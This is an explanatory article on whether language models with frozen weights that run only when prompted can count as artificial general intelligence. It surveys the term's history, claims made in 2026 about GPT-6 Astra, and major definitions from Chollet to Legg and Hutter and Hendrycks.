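# What it would take for a language model to count as artificial general intelligence: persistence, memory, continual learning, world models and initiative

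## How a language model runs, and where the term AGI came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only recognises faces. A large language model, the core of products such as ChatGPT, is a program that continues the text it is given. Since 2023 some researchers, and more recently some company executives, have said that these models are already AGI.

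Much of the resistance to that idea starts from two facts about how the models run. Developers normally stop changing a model's internal numbers before the public uses it, so conversations with users don't permanently change it. The model also computes only when another program calls it, and does nothing between calls. Whether either fact counts against a claim to AGI depends on what AGI requires. People have long disagreed about that, but much less about how the models run.

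### One request, step by step

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It consists of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine the output those operations produce from a given input. When a user sends a question, software combines it with any other material the model should use, such as the developer's instructions, earlier messages in the conversation, or a document. Together these form the context, which is the text and other input that the model can process during one call, and which has a maximum length.

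The model runs the context through its weights and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of them all. Suppose the question is in which month a company's financial year begins and, for simplicity, there are only three possible answers. Scores of 4 for January, 2 for April and 1 for July give probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The software then chooses a token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds the token to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the chosen token is a special marker for the end of the answer or the answer reaches a length limit. An answer of five hundred tokens takes roughly five hundred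 passes, and the weights stay the same throughout.

Training sets the model's weights. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the main task in training is predicting the next word in a passage of text. The training software compares the model's probabilities with the word that came next and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that word more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages of training use example answers written by people, or rewards for answers that succeed, and they also change the weights.

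After training, the developer deploys the model by copying the finished weights onto servers. Each copy only runs the forward calculation from context to probabilities, without checking its output against a correct answer or adjusting its weights. This is usually called having frozen weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes the standard picture, in which a model with fixed parameters carries no information from one interaction to the next, so every copy gives the same probabilities for the same input, regardless of the user or date. The model changes only if the developer or a customer deliberately changes it, for example through a new training run or fine-tuning, which is a smaller round of further training on selected material.

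### Monday's correction

Suppose that on Monday an office manager asks a model to draft a budget timetable. The draft starts the financial year in January. The manager replies that this company's year starts in April, and the model corrects the timetable. For the rest of the session, every answer uses the April date.

The correction is now part of the context, and the same weights give different scores when applied to a different context. With the manager's message included, the scores might be 6 for April, 2 for January and 1 for July, which gives April a probability of nearly 98 per cent. Researchers use the term in-context learning for a change in behaviour that comes from the context while the weights stay the same.

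On Tuesday the manager opens a new session and asks for a hiring plan by financial quarter. Monday's messages are not in the new context and the weights have not changed since Monday morning, so the probability of January is 84 per cent again, and the manager will most likely have to repeat the correction. If the random draw lands on April this time, Monday's conversation did not cause it. The provider may well have kept a log of that conversation, and may use it to train a later model, but the log has no effect on Tuesday's answer unless a program adds it to the new context.

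Such programs exist, and most commercial products include one. The general word for the software around a model is a harness. It calls the model, assembles its context, runs its tools and stores its notes. On Monday a harness with a memory feature could have saved a line to a file: "financial year begins in April". On Tuesday it places that line in the context before the manager's request, and the first draft comes out right, again without any change to the weights. (Whether a file of this kind deserves the name of memory is a question for later.)

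Pacchiardi and colleagues use a compact notation for the difference. A system has an internal state z, which may include past inputs, stored notes and the weights themselves, and its output is drawn at random from a probability distribution that depends on z and the input x. They call a system "frozen" only if it does not adapt at all, even within a conversation. In that case z never changes, so the output depends on x alone. If the system has a growing context, z changes from turn to turn and resets when the session ends, though an outside store can carry part of it into the next session. A model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour, as the office manager's did on Monday afternoon.

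Besides keeping notes, a harness can act on the model's output. When the output contains a request to search the web or run code, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Repeating this many times produces what the industry calls an agent. The harness can also contain a timer that calls the model every hour with no person present. So when a product works through the night on a long task, the model still runs one call at a time, as in the budget example, and the surrounding software provides everything that connects the calls.

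A result from September 2026 shows how much that software matters. ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and the agent has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra under two arrangements, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives both scores. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning state from one request to the next. Anyone who asks whether Astra can master a new environment, or whether it is AGI, therefore has to specify the arrangement.

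### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is older than language models of this kind. Its earliest known use is in Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, presented at a conference on molecular nanotechnology. American defence planners were then writing about a "revolution in military affairs" and about rival powers that might emerge between 2005 and 2025. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, argued that machines able to build things atom by atom, together with artificial general intelligence, would have consequences far beyond anything in those plans. He thought both might arrive within the first few decades of the twenty-first century.

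A small group of researchers, not the paper, put the phrase into circulation in the 2000s. They wanted to distinguish their aim from the specialised programs that then made up most of the field. Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a collection of essays on the subject, and Shane Legg, a former colleague, suggested "artificial general intelligence". A workshop followed in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and an annual conference began in 2008. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, when funding and confidence in AI were low, "people thought you were a nutcase" if you spoke of building real thinking machines.

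This group considered "general" the important word. Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point" on a scale that continues above it. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, also distinguishes generality from ability. He describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. By that standard, AGI arrived some years ago, as he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay. In popular use, though, the term has come to mix generality with superhuman ability, and some people now say "AGI" when they mean a conscious machine.

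Companies adopted the term through people like Legg, who wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008 and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, now part of Google. OpenAI, founded in 2015, made AGI its stated mission. For some years, its agreement with its investor Microsoft included terms that depended on AGI being achieved, but those terms are now gone. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

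### September 2026

The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September prompted that question. Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). This was his personal view, and OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*). He told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to judge for themselves, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. He was vaguer in an interview recorded before the launch, saying that the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

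Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared on the social network X that Astra had achieved AGI. He had declared AGI achieved twice before, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). The March declaration was based on a criterion, the ability to create a company worth a billion dollars. The September post omitted that criterion but mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train the model. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial interest in the announcement.

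Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society observed a week after the launch. The society adds that no generally accepted test exists. This omission makes the two statements hard to refute and nearly useless as evidence. Besides the ARC-AGI-3 result, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Goertzel, who had been using the model, told Musser that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he could not do alone, and that it lacked a creative spark. Even if all these reports are accurate, they do not show whether Astra is AGI, because they do not settle which abilities the term requires.

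### Necessary, sufficient and practical conditions

Arguments about what AGI requires use the logical terms "necessary" and "sufficient". A condition is necessary for AGI if nothing can be AGI without it, and sufficient if anything that meets it is AGI. A condition can be one without being the other. Having four sides is necessary for being a square but not sufficient, since a long thin rectangle has four sides too. Being a square is sufficient for having four sides, but other shapes also have them, so it isn't necessary. Several conditions can also be sufficient together when none is sufficient alone.

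A single counterexample can refute a claim that an ability is sufficient for AGI or a claim that it is necessary. A thermostat runs day and night, keeps its setting from week to week and starts the boiler without being asked. It is not intelligent in any sense relevant to AGI, so continuous running, stored state and unprompted action are not sufficient, even in combination. Claims of necessity are harder to test because the counterexample would have to be an AGI that lacks the ability, and no machine is universally accepted as an AGI. People therefore argue from human beings, the one agreed case of general intelligence, or from imagined machines.

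Human cases are limited evidence about language models, because the abilities needed for thinking may differ between people and a particular kind of machine. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system which masters it gains a much wider capacity along with it, which is close to claiming that language is sufficient for AGI. Musser points out that language is a separate faculty in people. Patients with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so humans don't need language for those abilities. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between linguistic and reasoning abilities. If that is right, the patients are poor evidence about what a model can do without language or gain from it.

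People who argue about AGI also often confuse abilities that are part of what the term means with abilities that are needed only in practice. Telling one illness from another is part of what it means to be a diagnostician. Doctors may need a stethoscope in practice, but someone who reached the same diagnoses with a scanner would still be a diagnostician. To sort a proposed requirement for AGI, one can imagine a system that does everything else the definition requires, and achieves the same results, without the ability in question. If one would still refuse to call it AGI, the ability is part of the meaning. Otherwise it is a practical condition, and engineers may find a way around it.

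Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether written notes were enough or whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously. Brockman answered that whether memory is "baked into the weights" is a detail, and that what matters is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt. On this view, learning is part of what AGI means, and changing the weights is only one way to achieve it. Brockman has a commercial reason to like this answer, since OpenAI sells systems that keep notes. But the interview also gives an engineering reason to be cautious about making a particular technique a condition for AGI, because such conditions go out of date. Brockman said that two years earlier people would have called very long contexts indispensable, but shorter contexts with a written scratchpad then turned out to go "unreasonably far". Some of the instruction files that OpenAI's staff carefully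 wrote for earlier models now make Astra perform worse.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, draws the line elsewhere. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet, and would learn better than people do from much less reading. Bach treats efficient learning as part of intelligence, whereas someone who judges a system only by the tasks it can finish would see the extra reading as a training expense. People would also disagree about the office manager's correction. Saving it in a one-line file is enough if AGI requires only that Monday's lesson still hold on Tuesday, but not if the model itself must have learned the lesson.

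## What the main definitions of AGI say about a model that does not change

Gubrud's 1997 paper introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" and defined it. According to *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the definition described systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that "can acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". A frozen language model manipulates general knowledge and, by most accounts, reasons with it. It is harder to say whether the model can acquire general knowledge, because it took in an enormous amount during training but keeps nothing from a session once the session ends.

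Some later definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it, and others on how it comes to be able to do new things. A frozen model tends to do well under the first type and badly under the second, but the length of the tasks matters nearly as much as the type of definition.

### Performance across many tasks

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) argues that the language models of that year had achieved the most important parts of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider generality the key property. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a language model can "perform competently at pretty much any information task" that people can do, as long as someone can put the task into words and measure the result. They compare these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer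 despite its low speed and small memory.

Much of their case rests on in-context learning. A user can describe an unfamiliar category, such as "equiantonyms" (opposites with the same number of letters), and ask for examples, and the model will attempt a task its developers did not anticipate. A frozen model therefore meets their definition, partly because it can learn from its context without changing its weights.

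Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also answer critics who insist that the weights must change. They call a criticism "prescriptive" if it requires a system both to pass a test and to be built a particular way. They argue that passing should be enough, and that anyone who disagrees should amend the test. For example, a critic who believes that an AGI must be able to learn a trade over a year could add a year in a trade to the test, without mentioning weights. A bare model, with its weights and context but no notes or tools from a harness, would almost certainly fail that test.

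In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) also concluded that current models are AGI. They start from the common idea of a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous. They point out that nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand; "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", and they want the same rule for machines.

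In the University of California's account of the article, Johnson describes three levels of evidence. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and shows competent practical and creative reasoning. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the expert level, and that few humans would reach the superhuman one. They reject several supposed requirements, including perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike architecture and autonomy. They also argue that industry leaders who demand "instant learning" are thinking more about profit than intelligence.

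On this account, neither frozen weights nor dependence on prompts disqualifies a model. But the definition is harder for a bare model to meet than this conclusion suggests. Daniel Story, one of the philosophers who commented at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do and then reject the demand for a body as "anthropocentric bias". Memory raises the same difficulty. Humans can learn something in January and use it in June, and if AGI means doing almost everything cognitive that humans do, this is one of those things. Another commenter, David Duffy, compared the models' lack of recall to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that leaves patients unable to form lasting new memories, and did not think this rules out general intelligence.

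Keeping a lesson seems to be part of most long tasks rather than one task among thousands, which makes being unable to do it a more damaging deficit. A person who can't do mental arithmetic has trouble with arithmetic, but a person who retains nothing they learned the day before has trouble with any project that takes two days. A bare model may be able to do "almost all" tasks if they are short, but it is far from able to do almost all the tasks that make up a person's working life.

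The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour. In principle, he argues, a large enough look-up table could give a suitable reply to anything a person typed, and nobody would call the table intelligent. People rightly credit other humans with intelligence because they know that humans produce answers in roughly the same way they do. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin considers its size irrelevant because the example is about what behaviour can prove. The table never changes and responds only to prompts, but the example is not an argument against frozen models, because revising the entries every night would not make the table more intelligent.

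Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, replaced the single threshold with levels. They rate a system by its breadth and by how it compares with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th, an "Exceptional" AGI reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the lowest AGI level, "Emerging", defined as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. They agreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig about generality but thought that unreliable answers in mathematics or programming should count against a model.

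Morris and colleagues' principles give mixed guidance on frozen weights. One is to judge capabilities and ignore processes, which rules out any demand that the weights change. Yet they also call "the ability to learn new tasks" a key prerequisite for generality, because developers can't prepare a system for every use in advance. They don't say explicitly whether learning within a context is enough, and they put "learn" in quotation marks when they summarise Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's case. But they list ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini as general systems, under a heading that includes "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", and all of these ran with frozen weights. So frozen weights can't disqualify a model under their scheme. Poor learning could still keep it at a low level, though they leave open whether a system must pass the learning tasks to reach a given level. *Measuring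 Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on their scheme with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from no AI to "AI as an Agent". At the "Consultant" level, the system takes a substantial part in the work "but only when invoked by a human", as a chatbot does. They expect more capable systems to make greater autonomy possible, but people may still choose to run a very capable system as a consultant. Under their definition, then, needing a prompt does not affect whether a system is AGI.

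Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which could also achieve exceptional feats such as producing new scientific theories and symphonies, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In his test, the system must first pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for a weak point, and if they find none, it counts as minimal AGI. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus objected to a similar definition from Legg, "virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do", as a subtle redefinition that moved the goalposts from what the two had publicly discussed a year earlier.

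Legg's threshold sets no condition on a model's weights. But testers could show within two days, rather than months, that a bare model does not retain what it is taught, by teaching it something on Monday and asking about it on Tuesday. The office manager discovered this without looking for it. A frozen model could pass only with a harness whose notes stayed reliable through months of deliberate attempts to make them fail.

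### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans ...". This definition sets no condition on the model's weights, and the word "systems" allows a harness to count as part of the candidate. "Outperform" and "most" set a high standard, and Morris and colleagues match this standard to their Exceptional level.

"Highly autonomous" is harder to interpret, because the charter leaves two readings open. It could describe a system that finishes long jobs without supervision. That is an engineering problem about reliability, and a frozen model with a timer, tools and good notes might qualify. It could also describe a system that sets its own goals by deciding which jobs are worth doing, which a model that waits for instructions does not do.

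The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, applies a similar standard to freelance work. It gives AI agents real projects and measures the share of results that are at least as good as a human professional's. These projects suit a frozen model better than most jobs do, because each one starts with a brief and ends on delivery. New employees are usually of little use in their first week, and become valuable by learning things that aren't in the job description.

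Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" comes closer to a real job in this respect, because it gives an AI several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought it dubious to equate "capable" with "capitalist". Still, the test requires a system to keep track of suppliers, customers and its own mistakes for months, and a model that remembered nothing from one day to the next would do this badly without notes.

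In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, but the definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose to settle when that had happened. According to documents reported by *The Information* in December 2024, a 2023 agreement instead defined AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Whether a system learns is irrelevant to that definition, so a chatbot whose model never changes would count as AGI if it could generate that much profit.

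The companies rewrote the arrangement in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 in any case, and would cover models developed after AGI.

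Microsoft's announcement did not include the definition that the panel would apply. Experts who reasoned like Chen and colleagues could have verified AGI from a frozen model's performance, which would have stopped the payments, while experts who thought that an AGI must keep learning after deployment would have refused to verify it on the same evidence. According to Microsoft, a joint statement in February 2026 confirmed that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

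Two months later, the question stopped affecting payments between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the amended agreement of 27 April, payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but other companies can now have one too. OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI; Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in force. The day before the amendment, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone without defining the term.

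### Efficiency in acquiring skills

Some well-known tests of AGI are meant to detect learning by setting a task that would take a person years. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the AI research institute MIRI, describes Goertzel's proposal that a robot should enrol at a university, attend classes "in the same way as humans" and get its degree. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test based on the jobs people do. In September 2026 the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra's results with a list of tests that included these two, Turing's imitation game and a set of ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

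The comparison found large gaps. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Johnson notes that in one study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a more capable internal model, and OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and check it. Unlike a person, who keeps the skill used to prove a theorem, a company may produce its next result with a different model.

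Another problem with Goertzel's test is that a language model may have already read the textbooks. It could then pass many of the exams without learning anything at the university, so its degree would be evidence of what it knew before it enrolled.

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, addresses this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by defining intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". Built-in knowledge or vast practice can make a system skilled without making it intelligent. Chollet's measure relates the skill a system gains to the prior knowledge and experience it needed, gives more credit for tasks that differ more from what it has met before, and averages over a range of tasks. If two systems reach the same skill at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent, other things being equal. Maudlin's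 look-up table scores zero because its makers supplied all the answers.

Chen and colleagues disagree with Chollet about what efficiency shows. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true of their chess, but it doesn't show which of them would learn the next game faster, which is what Chollet wants to know. Bach's complaint about machines that must read the entire internet also supports Chollet's view.

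How efficiently a frozen model learns, by Chollet's measure, depends on what counts as the learner. If it is the whole training process, learning is very inefficient because it requires so much text. If it is the finished model, everything in the weights counts as prior knowledge, and efficiency depends on how much the model can learn from a few moves in an unfamiliar environment. ARC-AGI-3 tests this, and Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of its levels. ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, but the result is strong evidence that a model can acquire a skill quickly with its weights fixed. Chollet's measure does not account for how long the model keeps that skill.

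### Adaptation with limited resources

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of a system "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge and resources are insufficient because the system has finite memory and processing power, and because new tasks can arrive at any moment, need an answer in limited time and may not resemble earlier ones. An intelligent system uses its past experience to do as well as it can under these conditions, and keeps revising its beliefs. Wang distinguishes this capacity from skill. A program can play superb chess without being intelligent in his sense, because its skill comes from its designers and stays the same however many games it plays.

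Wang's definition is the least favourable of the main definitions for a frozen model. The model works with insufficient knowledge, and it adapts a little within a session, as it did when the manager corrected the budget. But it is no better at holding conversations after ten million of them. If the adaptive system is instead taken to be the company, which collects logs and trains the next model, then the company is the candidate for AGI. A defender of the model might reply that Wang's definition does not require the adaptation to happen in the weights, so the whole product adapts if a harness's notes make it steadily better at its work. Whether notes can do that for new skills as well as new facts is partly an empirical question.

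In a 2025 overview of AGI research, Michael Timothy Bennett also settles on adaptation and describes an AGI as an "artificial scientist". Much of science consists of finding out that one was wrong. Suppose a model works on a drug for two years, and in the third month an experiment refutes an assumption found in thousands of papers in its training data. The weights still favour the old assumption. Every later session needs the refutation in its context, along with all the other results so far, and the model has to give them more weight than everything it absorbed in training. A scientist also decides which experiment to do next, so a system that waits for instructions lacks another ability the definition requires. A bare model could do brilliant work on a single problem and still be unable to run a research programme like this one.

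*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), an independent monograph, goes further and requires a system to change its own structure to fit the problem. Kriuk grants that language models cover a huge range of tasks, but objects that a large model facing a problem better suited to a decision tree (a simple chain of yes-or-no questions) "does not become a decision tree". This requirement seems too strict, because a human statistician doesn't become a decision tree either. She writes one and runs it, and a model with access to a computer can do the same.

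### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The simplest mathematical version of a performance definition is an average. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define a model's generality as its expected score over tasks drawn from some distribution. They prefer this to talking about intelligence because, in their comparisons, the models with the best ARC scores were often not the ones users preferred. The average doesn't take into account how a model works, so frozen weights affect it only through the model's scores. A bare model can score very well if most tasks in the distribution fit in one session, but its score falls as long tasks become more common. Dhar and colleagues also note that two systems can have the same average when one fails on trivial tasks and the other on the hardest. An average can therefore hide the fact that a model solves research-level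 mathematics but forgets when a client's financial year begins.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoided choosing a distribution by hand. They collected informal definitions from experts and distilled them into one: intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its intelligence. μ (mu) is an environment, meaning anything the agent could interact with, from a coin-guessing game to a simulated economy. Σ means adding up the expression after it for every environment that a computer program could produce. V(μ,π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

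K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent therefore scores highly if it earns a lot of reward in many environments, especially simple ones.

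The environment supplies an observation and a reward, the agent acts, and the cycle repeats. Every agent in this framework is prompt-driven, in the sense that it acts once in response to each observation, and being prompt-driven can't lower its score.

The agent π is a fixed rule that takes the whole history so far, with every observation, reward and action in order, and returns a probability for each possible next action. A system that learns also fits this definition. If it adjusts its weights after every exchange, its initial weights and its method of adjustment together determine what it will do after any given history, so they amount to a single fixed π. A frozen model that rereads the entire history before each action is also a single fixed π. If the two respond to every history with the same probabilities, they have the same V in every environment and therefore the same Υ, so frozen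 weights do not in themselves rule out a high Υ.

A real model, however, can use only as much of the history as fits in its context. Suppose a light flashes red or green with equal probability, and the player must then press "wait" n times before pressing the light's colour. A correct final press earns a reward of 1, and any wrong press ends the game with no reward. A player with access to the whole history can always earn 1. But if the model's context holds only the last L steps, and L is smaller than n, the context contains only waits when the model must choose a colour. If it presses red with probability p, it presses green with probability at most 1 − p, so its expected reward is at most ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. Better training can't raise that limit, because the light's colour is in neither the weights nor the context.

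Long games of this kind still count toward the sum. The game's program must specify n, which takes a little over log₂ n bits, so doubling the wait adds only about one bit and roughly halves the game's weight. A longer context recovers the lost reward only in games short enough to fit inside it.

If the rules let the player press anything during the wait, the model could get around the limit by pressing "red" repeatedly to keep the colour in its context, much as a harness copies notes into each new context. A system that could change its weights might store the colour there. The formula treats both solutions alike, since all that matters is whether the past can still affect the next action. The office manager's model has the same problem as the player with the short context, because on Tuesday it can no longer use what happened on Monday.

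The formula also has weaknesses as a definition of AGI. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out an exact score, and Legg and Hutter's scale has no threshold for AGI. The formula ignores how much time and computing power an agent uses. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggested in the discussion at Daily Nous that behaviour suited to one's circumstances presumably includes acting quickly enough, and Wang builds limits on these resources into his definition. Without such limits, a table that lists the best action for every history up to some enormous length is a valid π, so Maudlin's unintelligent table gets an excellent score.

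### Verdicts on a bare model

| Definition | What it requires | Are frozen weights a bar? | Is waiting for a prompt a bar? | Main difficulty for a bare model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Competence at almost any information task that people can describe | No | No | None on their own test |
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all human cognitive tasks | No | No | Tasks that last longer than a session |
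| Morris and colleagues | A given percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, with learning among them | No | No, autonomy has its own scale | Short-lived learning may lower its level |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Typical human cognitive tasks, with no weak point found in months | No | Not specified | Testers would soon find the forgetting |
| OpenAI charter | High autonomy and better results than humans at most valuable work | No | Depends on the meaning of "autonomous" | Long jobs and unsupervised work |
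| Chollet | Efficient acquisition of new skills | No, if learning in context counts | No | The amount of experience behind the weights |
| Wang | Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Yes, unless the system adapts by other means | Not in itself | Nothing learned in use lasts |
| Bennett | An artificial scientist | Probably, for long research | Probably | Results outgrow the context |
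| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | No | No | Limited context; no threshold for AGI |

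## How much a missing ability lowers an AGI score

Under Legg's definition, a bare model isn't minimal AGI because it forgets, but the definition gives no way to measure how far short the model falls. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a percentage score to measure this. To count as AGI, a system must at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper divides this standard into ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

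They took the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists built it by giving people many tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together, a method called factor analysis. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another, which suggests both draw on the same ability. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

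| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition-level algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Discover the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
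| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Storage is the only ability for which GPT-5 got no points. Both totals are now old, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only these two models, with no total for GPT-6 Astra or its rivals. Some of GPT-5's scores are probably an outdated guide to newer models. For example, it got no points for adaptation, a one-point test in which a system has to infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate that skill to ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra has since done very well.

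A total of 100 is also more than most graduates would get. Full marks in mathematics require multivariable calculus and competition-level geometry, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 describes someone highly proficient in every area, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. Nearly everyone would score below 100, so missing it by a few points is poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. This reasoning doesn't apply to a score of zero in an area.

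### What the storage tests require

In the storage tests, a tester presents material in one session and asks about it in a new one, after the system has had 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. External tools such as web search must be off. Four of the ten points are for linking pieces of information. For example, the system might meet several fictional people and later have to say who the botanist was, put names to voices, or apply a cipher it learned two days before. Three points are for remembering the gist of a 3,000-word story, a film or last week's conversations. The last three are for recalling details exactly, such as a phone number, a circuit diagram or a list of 10 to 20 words.

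In one example, which resembles the office manager's problem, a user mentions that they now weigh 160 pounds, not 155, and a week later asks the system to calculate their body mass index. The system should use the new weight without a reminder.

A bare model can't pass these tests except by luck, so anyone who knew how it runs could have predicted the zero.

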